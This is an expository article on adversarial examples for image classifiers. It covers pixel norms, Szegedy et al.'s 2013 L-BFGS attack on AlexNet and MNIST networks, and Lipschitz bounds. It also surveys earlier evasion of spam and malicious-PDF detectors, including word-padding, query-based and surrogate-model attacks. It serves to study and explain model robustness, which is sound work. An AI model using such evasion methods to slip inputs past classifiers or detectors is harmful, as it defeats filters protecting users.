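# Imperceptible adversarial perturbations to images, from the 2013 discoveries to attacks on the vision of AI agents

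## How an image classifier decides and how changes to an image are measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. The best-known examples are photographs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took a picture that AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, had labelled correctly. They altered its pixels by an amount that is hard to see, and AlexNet then labelled it "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The perturbation is the set of changes they made to the pixels.

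The network's input helps explain how such a change can exist and how "hard to see" might be expressed as a number.

### An image as a list of numbers

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each made up of one or more numbers. In the common 8-bit format, a greyscale pixel is a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour pixel has three such numbers, for red, green and blue (Birchfield, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). That allows about 16 million colours. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, is based on the suspicion that classifiers don't need this much precision and that the excess mostly gives attackers more ways to alter an image.

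Researchers usually divide every pixel value by 255, so that values run from 0 to 1 and the smallest possible step in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.0039. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) conclude in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a sensible classifier should give the same answer to two inputs that differ by less than this everywhere. A perturbation calculated in exact decimals must also still work after rounding if the result is to be saved as an ordinary image.

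The scale from 0 to 1 is a convention, and some models use another. In one demonstration on a network called GoogLeNet, Goodfellow and colleagues give the size of their change as 0.007, which they say matches the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts it to real numbers. On the 0-to-1 scale, the same bit is worth 0.0039. The size of a change is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the pixels were scaled.

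Writing out the grid row by row gives one long list of values, which is a vector, x. The picture can then be treated as a single point in a space with one dimension per value. A perturbation r is an arrow from that point to a nearby one, x + r. The only hard constraint is that every value of x + r must lie between 0 and 1, since otherwise x + r is not a picture.

Two image collections of very different sizes recur throughout this research. One, MNIST, contains handwritten digits. LeCun, Cortes and Burges distribute it on their page *The MNIST Database*, with 60,000 examples for training and 10,000 for testing, all centred and scaled to the same size. Each is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that each pixel roughly encodes "ink" or "no ink", and people can still read the digits after quite heavy changes.

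ImageNet is a collection of photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual contest built on it, which began in 2010 and covers hundreds of object categories and millions of images. AlexNet takes these photographs as colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each image has 150,528 values, 192 times as many as an MNIST digit.

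ImageNet is also hard to classify. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained a network much like AlexNet on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. The network's first guess was wrong on 39.7% of the unaltered validation images, and its top five guesses all missed the right label on 17.7%. Experiments on attacks therefore have to start with images the model classifies correctly, because on the others an "attack" succeeds without any change to the image.

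### From pixels to a label

A classifier is a function that takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each class. The label is the class with the highest score. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual form for neural networks, in which the raw scores are called logits and a final step called softmax converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. For example, it converts scores of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "ostrich" into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which people treat as probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change the label.

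With two classes, a classifier needs only one score, g(x), and assigns one label if the score is negative and the other if not. The points where g(x) is exactly zero form the decision boundary. With more classes, the boundary between two of them lies where their scores tie for highest. The score changes smoothly as the image changes, but the label changes abruptly, and only at the boundary. If a small change doesn't flip the label, only someone who can see the score can tell whether it moved the image toward the boundary.

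The simplest classifier is linear. It multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, then adds the results and a constant b, giving the score g(x) = w·x + b. Suppose an "image" has only two pixels and its score is 3x₁ − x₂ − 1. At (0.40, 0.10) the score is 0.10. Lowering the first pixel by 0.03 and raising the second by 0.03 changes the score to −0.02, so the label flips. Here the boundary is a straight line. With 784 pixels it is a flat surface of 783 dimensions, called a hyperplane.

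Many hyperplanes may separate the same two sets of training examples. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes how a support vector machine (SVM) picks the one farthest from its nearest example. That distance is the margin. Real data rarely separate this cleanly, so a "soft-margin" SVM lets some examples violate the margin but penalizes them for it. Examples beyond the margin on their correct side don't affect the boundary, and those exactly on the margin are the support vectors that give the method its name. An SVM can also curve its boundary by using a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. The score of a new image is then a weighted sum of its similarities to particular training examples, plus a constant.

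Neural networks get their curved boundaries by stacking layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The most common function when Carlini and Wagner wrote replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output of one layer is the input of the next. Without the nonlinear step, the stack would be equivalent to a single linear classifier. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, followed by three ordinary layers. It has about 60 million parameters.

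### Loss, and two different gradients

Sixty million parameters are too many to set by hand, so they are set by training, which requires a measure of how wrong the model is on a given example. This measure is called the loss. For classifiers it is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. In the three-class example above, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows an ostrich.

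A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to calculate how much the loss would rise or fall with a small change in each weight. Together, these rates of change form the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Training keeps the images fixed and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, repeating this over the whole training set many times.

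The input gradient measures how the loss changes with the pixel values when the model is held fixed. Zemel remarks in *COMS 4995 Lecture 7* that the computations used in training are enough to obtain it, although training never uses it. For AlexNet, the weight gradient has about 60 million entries and the input gradient has 150,528, one for each colour value of each pixel. If the entry for a value is 5, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.05. Together, the entries give the direction in which the loss rises fastest for a step of a given Euclidean length.

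Simonyan and colleagues used the input gradient to find out which parts of a photograph a network relies on. They took the gradient of a class's score (a score has an input gradient just as the loss does) and marked the pixels where it was large. With some further processing, this located objects in the 2013 ImageNet contest with an error of 46.4%, although nobody had trained the network to locate objects. The winning entry, which was trained to do so, had an error of 29.9%. The input gradient therefore carries information about the object in the picture. It also shows how to change the picture with the most effect. Simonyan and colleagues describe it in similar terms, saying that a large entry marks a pixel that needs to change least to affect the score most.

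For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is the weight vector w at every image, so it exactly predicts how much the score will change for a change to the image of any size. A neural network's score is nonlinear, so its gradient gives only a linear approximation, which holds close to the image and may fail farther away.

The gradient can also nearly vanish. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) write out the gradient for a small network with one hidden layer and an output g between 0 and 1. Every entry contains the factor g(1 − g), which is 0.25 when the network is undecided, at g = 0.5, and about 0.001 when g is 0.999. The gradient of a very confident network of this type therefore gives almost no indication of how to change the image, even if a decision boundary is nearby. One remedy is to use the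 raw scores from before the final squashing step. Simonyan and colleagues did so for a slightly different reason: a softmax probability can rise merely because the other classes' scores fall.

### How large is a change?

A perturbation r is itself a list of numbers, r₁ to rₙ, one for each pixel value, and there are several reasonable ways to boil it down to a single size. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the three standard formulas side by side:

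- The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes: |r₁| + … + |rₙ|.
- The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length: the square root of r₁² + … + rₙ².
- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, and ignores all the others.

Szegedy and colleagues use a fourth measure for their digits, the root mean square (RMS) distortion. It is the square root of the average squared change, or equivalently the L2 norm divided by √n. Some attacks limit the number of altered pixels, known as L0. In their survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Akhtar and Mian (2018) found that limits on L2 or L-infinity were more common.

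Suppose each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image changes by the smallest possible step, 1/255. The L-infinity norm and the RMS distortion are then both 1/255, or about 0.0039, because every value changes by the same amount. The L1 norm is 150,528/255, or about 590. The L2 norm is 1/255 times the square root of 150,528 (about 388), or about 1.52. The table compares this change with two very different ones.

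| Change to a 224 × 224 colour image | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | RMS distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 1/255 | 0.0039 | 1.52 | 590 | 0.0039 |
| One value moves from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0026 |
| A black patch of 10 × 10 pixels turns white | 1 | 17.3 | 300 | 0.045 |

The order of the three changes by size depends on the norm. The faint change to the whole image is by far the smallest under L-infinity, the largest under L1, and between the other two under L2.

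A limit on the L1 norm allows very different changes to an image. In an experiment on MNIST digits, Biggio and colleagues limited the total change to 5,000 grey levels, which is an L1 norm of about 19.6 on the 0-to-1 scale. An attacker could reach that limit by changing each of the 784 pixels by a little over 6 grey levels, for an L2 norm of 0.70, or by turning about 20 pixels from black to white and leaving the rest unchanged, for an L2 norm of about 4.4.

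L2 norms are also hard to compare between images of different sizes, because they grow with the number of pixels. Moving every value by 1/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.52 on the colour photograph but only 0.11 on an MNIST digit. An L2 norm of 1.52 on a digit would mean an RMS distortion of 0.054, or about 14 grey levels. L-infinity and RMS distortion do not grow with the number of pixels, so they are easier to compare across datasets. Carlini and Wagner call the L2 distance "root-mean-square" in passing, but their formula is the plain Euclidean length, which is 388 times the RMS distortion on a 224 by 224 colour image.

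Once researchers have chosen a measure, they can set a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker is allowed to make. No norm guarantees that a change within a small budget will be invisible. The budget defines a region around the original image, which is a ball for an L2 budget and a cube for an L-infinity budget. The two shapes are similar in two or three dimensions but not in 150,528, where a corner of the cube is 388 times as far from its centre as the middle of a face is. A perturbation that changes each value by at most 1/255 can therefore move the image a Euclidean distance of up to 1.52.

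## The smallest change that alters a label (Szegedy et al. 2013)

Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, not to attack them. By 2013 these networks had become very good at recognizing images and speech, but training had set their inner workings automatically and people struggled to interpret them. The team reported two findings that they called counter-intuitive. The first concerns the meaning of single units inside a network. The second, which made the paper famous, is that a barely visible change to an image can alter the network's answer. The evidence for the first finding is thinner, and in late 2026 researchers were again arguing over what single units mean.

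### Single units and random directions

Each unit, or neuron, in a layer of a network outputs one number, called its activation. A layer of 4,096 units turns every image x into a list of 4,096 activations, written φ(x). That list is also a point in a space, with one dimension per unit. Before 2013, researchers tried to find out what a unit stood for by running many images through the network and looking at the ones that gave the unit its highest activations. If those images all showed dogs' faces, for example, they took the unit to be a dog-face detector.

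The method rests on the assumption that single units are the right things to examine. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by examining random directions instead. A random direction combines all of a layer's units in random proportions, and images can be ranked by their score on it just as they can for a single unit. They tried this on a convolutional network trained on MNIST and on AlexNet, using images that were not in the training data. The top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a unit. Among the digits, the top images for one unit shared a diagonal straight stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning is in the layer's whole space of activations rather than in individual units.

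The evidence consists of rows of pictures, which the team judged by eye. They did not score the resemblance or compare the rows with randomly chosen images, and people are good at finding a pattern in ten pictures. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that included such a control, on BERT, a 2018 language model. Annotators looked for a common pattern in small sets of sentences. They found one in 80% of the sets that most activated a single unit, in 82% of the sets for a random direction, and in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. So the 2013 observation holds up in a very different model, but we can't learn much from it, because top examples along almost any direction may resemble one another, whether or not the network uses that direction.

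Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) ran a more demanding test in *Network Dissection*. They used a library of pictures in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize places, they found the regions where the unit was most active. A unit counted as a detector of "lamp" if those regions overlapped the marked lamps well enough. Then they rotated the layer's axes at random, so that each new axis was a mixture of all 256 units, and counted again. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer can undo it and the network then classifies every image as before. If random directions were as meaningful as units, the count should have stayed about the same.

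The most likely reason the original axes are special is that the nonlinear step acts on each unit separately, for example by replacing its negative values with zero. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeats the rotation test on newer image networks with and without that step. An ordinary ResNet-50 lost interpretable units under rotation, as AlexNet had. A version without the nonlinear step did not, and in another network, ConvNeXt, the number of interpretable units rose.

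In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, made a much bolder case for single units. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related ones. (Positive and negative activations count as separate poles.) Cammarata also retrained the image network InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, whose last layer had looked like arbitrary mixtures. With ordinary architectural improvements, and at the same size and on the same data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret, by Cammarata's assessment. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards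 as a single thing.

Two more detailed studies followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe most neurons of another Qwen model as having one function, or one that far outweighs the rest, though they also find some that respond to unrelated things. They wrote short descriptions of neurons and gave them to a second model, which could then distinguish passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Testing whether a description predicts when a neuron fires is better than only looking at the neuron's top examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, studied what a neuron adds to a language model's output. They found it adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than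 "each neuron has one meaning", because a neuron can add the same concept in response to unrelated subjects. One of their neurons adds the name "John" both when a text concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel.

At least one reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), is sceptical. It measures how many neurons 23 open language models need on each token, or piece of text, to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if each neuron were perfectly legible, there could be too many for anyone to read. The reply does not test the 90% figure.

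Szegedy and colleagues claimed only that random directions look as meaningful as individual neurons, so a high share of understandable neurons does not contradict them. Bau and colleagues compared the two directly by rotating the representation, and found the original units much easier to interpret than the rotated directions. The 2013 conclusion about units was probably too strong, at least for layers with a nonlinear step, but the rest of the paper does not depend on it.

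### The nearest image with another label

Looking at top images shows what a network responds to most strongly, but reveals little about how it behaves on images close to an ordinary photograph. Researchers had mostly assumed that if a network classifies an image x correctly, it will also give the correct class a high probability at every point within some small distance of x. Szegedy and colleagues tested this assumption by looking for the nearest point at which it fails.

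Let f be the classifier, x an image with m pixel values between 0 and 1, and l a label other than the one f gives to x. They look for the perturbation r that solves this problem:

- minimize ‖r‖₂
- subject to f(x + r) = l
- and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The first line minimizes the Euclidean length of the change r. The second requires the classifier to label the changed image l, a particular wrong answer chosen in advance, which makes this a targeted attack. The third keeps x + r a valid image. Szegedy and colleagues write D(x, l) for the changed image, which is the closest image to x that the classifier labels l, or one of the closest if several tie.

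For a linear classifier with two classes, one line of algebra gives the smallest change. The boundary is flat, so the shortest path to it runs along the weight vector w, and the distance is |g(x)|/‖w‖₂, provided the path doesn't leave the box. For example, the two-pixel score 3x₁ − x₂ − 1 is 0.10 at the point (0.40, 0.10). The weight vector is (3, −1), with length √10, so the boundary is 0.10/√10 ≈ 0.032 away. Lowering the first pixel by 0.03 and raising the second by 0.01 reaches the boundary, and going slightly further flips the label. Moving both pixels by 0.03 in the same directions also flips it, but that change has a length of 0.042 because it moves the second pixel more, even though that pixel has less effect on the score.

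There is no such formula for a deep network. Its boundary is curved, and the region of images labelled "ostrich" may have any shape and may be in several pieces. The constraint f(x + r) = l is also hard to work with, because the label stays the same until it flips and so doesn't show which way to change r. The space is far too large to search exhaustively, with 150,528 dimensions for AlexNet. Szegedy and colleagues call the exact computation "a hard problem" in general, without proving that it is, and approximate it instead.

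### A penalty, a line search and L-BFGS

The first step is to replace the all-or-nothing constraint with something smooth. The loss for the label l is a natural choice, because it falls gradually as the network gives l a higher probability. The new problem is to minimize

c|r| + loss_f(x + r, l), subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m.

The procedure measures the loss against the wrong label and lowers it by changing the image instead of the network's weights. The number c > 0 sets how heavily the procedure penalizes larger changes.

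In the formula, c multiplies the size of the change r. If c is very large, the penalty for any change outweighs the benefit, so the best r is zero and the label stays the same. If c is very small, the search changes the image more than is needed to get the label l. At some value in between, the image only just gets the new label. Szegedy et al. find this value by a line search, solving the whole problem again for each c they try. They write that they want the "minimum" c that works, but this is probably a slip, since the smallest change should come with the largest c that works.

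For each value of c, an algorithm called L-BFGS (limited-memory BFGS, named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno) minimizes the objective. Simple gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. Newton's method also uses the curvature to determine how far to step, but for AlexNet's input a full table of curvatures would have about 23 billion entries. L-BFGS estimates the curvature from how the gradient changed over its last few steps, without storing the table. The box-constrained version keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1 throughout. It uses only the loss and the input gradient from the network.

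Szegedy and colleagues say that this method would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, which roughly means shaped like a single bowl. A neural network's loss can have many valleys, and L-BFGS may settle in one that is not the deepest. The result is still an adversarial example, which can be checked by running the network on it, but a smaller perturbation might also change the label. Every "minimum distortion" in the paper is therefore an upper limit on the true minimum, and any error makes the networks look more stable than they are.

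### Results on photographs and digits

The search succeeded on every sample the team tried, in every network they studied. For AlexNet, they show randomly chosen photographs that the network labelled correctly before the change and as an ostrich after it. They had to magnify the differences ten times to make them visible on the page. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508.

If this is the RMS distortion they define for their digits, on the same 0-to-1 scale, it equals about 1.7 grey levels out of 255 per value, or a Euclidean length of about 2.5 for the whole change.

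Their other large network, QuocNet, had about a billion parameters and was trained on some 10 million unlabeled YouTube images. The team put a simple car detector on top of its last layer without changing the layers below. Again they could slightly change pictures that the detector recognized as cars so that it no longer did. They give examples of these pictures for QuocNet but no average distortion, so the results show that the effect exists there but not much about its size.

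The team took most of its measurements on the MNIST digits. It trained six classifiers on them and measured the average distortion needed to reduce each one's accuracy on the training set to zero. Three were linear and differed only in weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Two were networks with two hidden layers. The sixth placed a classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and left the autoencoder's layer unchanged.

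| MNIST classifier | Test error | Average minimum distortion (RMS) | In grey levels | As an L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 16 | 1.7 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.1 | 26 | 2.8 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 36 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 15 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 17 | 1.8 |
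| Autoencoder with 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 | 22 | 2.4 |

Greater accuracy added almost no stability. The network with 200-unit layers makes about a fifth as many mistakes on unaltered test digits as the first linear classifier, yet nearly the same distortion fools both. The classifier that takes the most distortion to fool is also the least accurate, and misclassifies one unaltered digit in five. The researchers had deliberately given it an extremely high weight decay to test whether adversarial examples would still exist. Such examples did exist, but they took a little over twice as much distortion as for either of the other two classifiers.

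Heavy weight decay must have helped the linear classifier by moving its decision boundaries, since shrinking the weights alone would not be enough. Smaller weights make the score less sensitive, but halving w and b together also halves the score everywhere and leaves the boundary where it was, so the distance |g(x)|/‖w‖₂ does not change. Moving the boundaries presumably also made the classifier less accurate.

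By the table's measure, AlexNet is much more fragile than the digit classifiers, since 0.0065 is about a ninth of 0.058. By Euclidean length it is less fragile, with 2.5 for the photographs against 1.6 for the digits. Both comparisons are correct. The order reverses because AlexNet's input has far more values, and Euclidean length grows with their number. Spreading a change over so many values helps to hide it from a person, but whether high dimension causes the fragility was left to later theories.

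### The comparison with random noise

The classifiers made fewer errors on digits with random noise than on adversarial digits, even when the noise was much larger than the adversarial distortion. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the digits, a separate random amount for every pixel. At a standard deviation of 1, the typical change to a pixel is as large as the whole range from black to white. People can hardly read these digits, but the accuracy was still 51%, where guessing would give about 10%. The adversarial digits, with distortions of around 0.06, are easy to read, yet the classifiers they were made for got none of them right.

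Milder random noise also caused far fewer errors than adversarial distortion. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the two networks with hidden layers made no errors on the training digits. At 0.3, the network with 200-unit layers got 4.3% of them wrong, while an adversarial distortion of 0.065 was enough to make it get all of them wrong.

Some geometry accounts for much of the gap. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 on 784 pixels moves a digit a total distance of about 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. But it moves in a random direction, and in 784 dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular one. Along the single direction that leads to the nearest boundary, the noise typically covers a distance of only about 0.3. The adversarial change puts its whole length, about 1.8, into a direction that leads somewhere. So a classifier can shrug off large random disturbances and still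 have a boundary close by, and this is why testing with noise had not exposed the problem. (The authors' own guess was that adversarial examples sit in rare "pockets" of the input space.)

It also shows that the search did not work by degrading the image. Some of the altered digits fooled classifiers that the search had never used, which is even harder to attribute to the quirks of one network.

### How much each layer can magnify a change

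Having found that tiny changes at the input produce large ones at the output, Szegedy and colleagues asked how much magnification a network's weights allow. Their tool is the Lipschitz constant. A layer φₖ has a Lipschitz constant of at most Lₖ if, for every input x and every change r,

‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(x + r)‖ ≤ Lₖ‖r‖.

In words, the layer never stretches a change to more than Lₖ times its length. If one layer can stretch a change by up to a factor of 3 and the next by up to a factor of 4, the two together can stretch it by at most a factor of 12. So the product of all the layers' constants limits how much the whole network can stretch a change.

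A layer that multiplies by a matrix W, adds constants and then sets negative results to zero can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most the largest singular value of W, also known as its operator norm. Adding constants doesn't change differences, and setting negatives to zero never moves two points further apart. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, never increases distances either. A convolutional layer also multiplies by a matrix, but an enormous one, so "Intriguing properties of neural networks" uses the Fourier transform to break it into many small matrices, one for each spatial frequency, and takes the largest norm among them.

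Their bounds for AlexNet's eight layers are:

| Layer | Upper bound on stretching |
|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 2.75 |
| Convolutional 2 | 10 |
| Convolutional 3 | 7 |
| Convolutional 4 | 7.5 |
| Convolutional 5 | 11 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 |

Every bound is above 1, including the first layer's, so instability could begin at the input. The product of the bounds is about 790,000, leaving out AlexNet's contrast-normalization steps, which the paper bounds separately. By this measure, an adversarial change to a photograph of average length, 2.5, could shift AlexNet's raw scores by up to 2 million.

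Szegedy et al. warn that a bound of 790,000 doesn't prove the network is unstable. It means that the network stretches no change by more than that factor, but the largest actual stretch may be far smaller. Multiplying the layers' bounds assumes that the direction each layer stretches most comes out pointing along the direction the next layer stretches most, through all eight layers, which may not happen. For example, if one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a bound of 2 and the product is 4, yet together they leave every input unchanged. A network with a large product can therefore be stable, and the paper's only proof that AlexNet is unstable is the adversarial examples themselves.

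A small product would guarantee that perturbations below a certain length can't change the label. Suppose the top raw score leads the runner-up by 10. To overturn that lead, a change must shift the list of scores by a length of at least 10/√2, or about 7.1. If the whole network stretched changes at most 2 times, no perturbation shorter than about 3.5 could change the label, whatever algorithm the attacker used. With the bound of 790,000, the guarantee covers only perturbations shorter than about 0.000009. On the 0-to-1 scale, changing a single value of an 8-bit image by one level already has a length of 0.0039, so the guarantee covers no altered 8-bit image.

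Szegedy and colleagues suggest that training could penalize each layer's bound to reduce their product, but they do not test this. They also note that while the bounds may explain why nearby errors exist, they do not explain why separately trained networks share them.

### What the experiments left out

Szegedy and colleagues used the convolutional network they trained on MNIST only in their test of units and random directions. They say they had no adversarial results for convolutional networks on the digits, but expected such networks to behave similarly, based on their first look at AlexNet, which is convolutional. Their careful measurements are therefore of linear classifiers and small fully connected networks on tiny greyscale digits, and their comparisons with noise also use digits. For the kind of network used on photographs, the evidence is an average over 64 images and some striking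 pictures.

The team also judged by eye that the changes are hard to see, and ran no experiment on human viewers. They did not know how common adversarial examples are and left that question to future research. They found one close to every image they tested, but such examples could fill a large part of the space around each image or almost none of it.

The search assumes that whoever runs it has the network's parameters, can compute exact gradients as often as they like, and can feed altered pixel values directly to the network. People studying their own model normally have this access. An outsider trying to get something past someone else's classifier may have much less, and usually wants more than the smallest possible change.

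## Evasion as an attack with a goal, knowledge and limits (Biggio et al. 2013)

Spammers are outsiders of this kind. They can't read the parameters of the filters they are trying to get past, and a message that only just gets through today may be blocked tomorrow. For about a decade before 2013, researchers working on spam filters and malware detectors had been studying a problem they called evasion, in which an attacker changes an input so that an already trained classifier lets it pass, without altering the training data.

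### Spam filters from 2004

Naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the time, gives each word a weight that depends on how much more often the word appears in spam than in legitimate mail. It adds up the weights of a message's words and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. This makes it a linear classifier, and a spammer can lower the total by adding words with negative weights.

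Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. In the simplest version, the adversary loses one point for each added word and gains 20 for each spam message that gets through, so adding up to 20 words is worthwhile. For each message, the adversary looks for the "minimum cost camouflage", the altered version that gets past the filter with the fewest points lost. On a collection of 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones, naive Bayes missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered. It missed all 481 when the adversary could add words, and 408 when the adversary could only replace words with synonyms.

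Dalvi and colleagues also built a filter that accounts for the possibility that an innocent-looking message is disguised spam. It missed only 93 of the 481 messages with added words, about as many as the ordinary filter missed with no adversary. However, their adversary assumed it was facing the ordinary filter. When the team let the two sides respond to each other over many rounds, their strategies didn't always stabilize. Words that had disguised spam in one round stopped helping when the filter was retrained, so the adversary dropped them, and they then became useful again.

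That adversary also knows the filter completely, which Lowd and Meek considered unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* (2005). Their attacker can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. They proved that, for a linear filter that checks which words are present, this attacker can find a disguise that needs at most twice as many changes as the best one, with a number of tests that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. On filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, more than half of the disguises they found were within 17% of the best possible. The median number of test messages was still large, from about 9,000 to 261,000 depending on the filter and the word list.

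A spammer who doesn't need the best disguise can succeed with much less. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek got half of the blocked spam past either of two filters by adding 150 words or fewer, chosen without any feedback from the filter. When they could test messages on the filter, 30 words were enough. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already padding their messages with them.

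The maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes in ordinary testing but was easier to fool. In the experiments with test messages, disguising a message took a median of 10 to 12 changes against the maximum-entropy filter and 23 to 34 against naive Bayes. The maximum-entropy filter gave some words very large weights, so a few of those words had a large effect on its decision.

*Wild Patterns*, a history of the field (Biggio and Roli, 2017), recounts how spammers began in 2005 to put their text inside attached images, where text filters couldn't find it. When filter designers responded with software that reads text in images, spammers covered the images with random noise patterns.

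### Why nonlinear classifiers seemed safe

In a linear filter, a good word lowers the score by the same amount whatever else the message contains. In a nonlinear classifier, the word's effect can depend on the rest of the message, and by about 2010 many researchers thought that this would make such classifiers harder to evade. Šrndić and Laskov (2013) tested the idea in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*. Their detector describes each PDF file by the paths in its internal structure and classifies it using an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. The kernel measures the similarity of two inputs as e^(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster if γ is large. The detector classified 99.96% of files correctly in the laboratory.

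Šrndić and Laskov then attacked it themselves, with full knowledge of the model. They assumed that an attacker can add content to a malicious file but can't remove any without breaking it. Adding the features with the most negative weights defeated a linear SVM, but this method did not work on the RBF version. So they took the benign file that the SVM classified most confidently as benign and copied all its features into the descriptions of 5,000 malicious files. The number of malicious files that the detector missed rose from 28 to 30. They give this as a success rate of 0.025%, although 2 in 5,000 is 0.04%. The same attack worked about half the time against a linear SVM. They had no rigorous explanation for the difference, but concluded that the robustness must come from the nonlinearity, which is mathematically hard to invert.

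The results don't support that conclusion. Adding benign features to a malicious file works well against a linear classifier, which scores each feature separately. An RBF SVM compares the whole file with whole training files, and a malicious file that keeps all its original features need not be close to any benign file, even after all the benign features are added. The experiment measured how poorly this attack suited this classifier. Biggio and Roli argue that testing a system against an attack that wasn't designed for it gives no useful information about its security against a more powerful attack that was.

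The input gradient shows an attacker which way to change the input, for nonlinear as well as linear classifiers, so the attacker doesn't have to invert anything either. Biggio and Roli recall that reading the PDF paper gave them this idea. Šrndić and Laskov joined them as co-authors on the paper that carried it out.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Biggio and colleagues first state their assumptions about the attacker, so that readers can see what a result depends on. The attacker has a malicious input and wants the classifier to label it legitimate. The attacker's knowledge may include the training data, the features that describe each input, the type of learning algorithm, the trained parameters, and the labels the classifier gives to inputs the attacker chooses.

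Biggio et al. build two scenarios from this list. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the features, the type of classifier and the trained model, which researchers now call a white-box attack. An attacker with limited knowledge has the features and the type of classifier, but not the parameters or the training data. This attacker collects similar data, labels it by querying the target if possible, trains a surrogate model on it and attacks the surrogate. Under a broad definition this is a black-box attack, because the attacker lacks the parameters. Biggio and Roli call it "gray-box" and doubt that anyone ever attacks with no knowledge. Someone attacking an image classifier knows at least that the inputs are pixels, and roughly what sort of pictures it was trained on.

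In their 2014 chapter on SVMs, Biggio and colleagues give two good reasons to test against an attacker with perfect knowledge. The test shows the worst case, and a defence that depends on a secret fails when the secret gets out. Šrndić and Laskov mention that this can happen when a detector runs on users' own computers, because attackers can then reverse-engineer the model.

The last part of the model is the attacker's capability. The attacker can alter only the inputs at test time, and each altered input x must stay within a distance d_max of the original x⁰. The distance should reflect how much a change hinders the attacker's aim. A spammer who changes too many words loses the sales pitch, and a malicious PDF that grows too large spreads more slowly. Other limits depend on the application. In a PDF file, for example, the attacker can add objects but can't easily remove them, and adding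 one may change several features at once.

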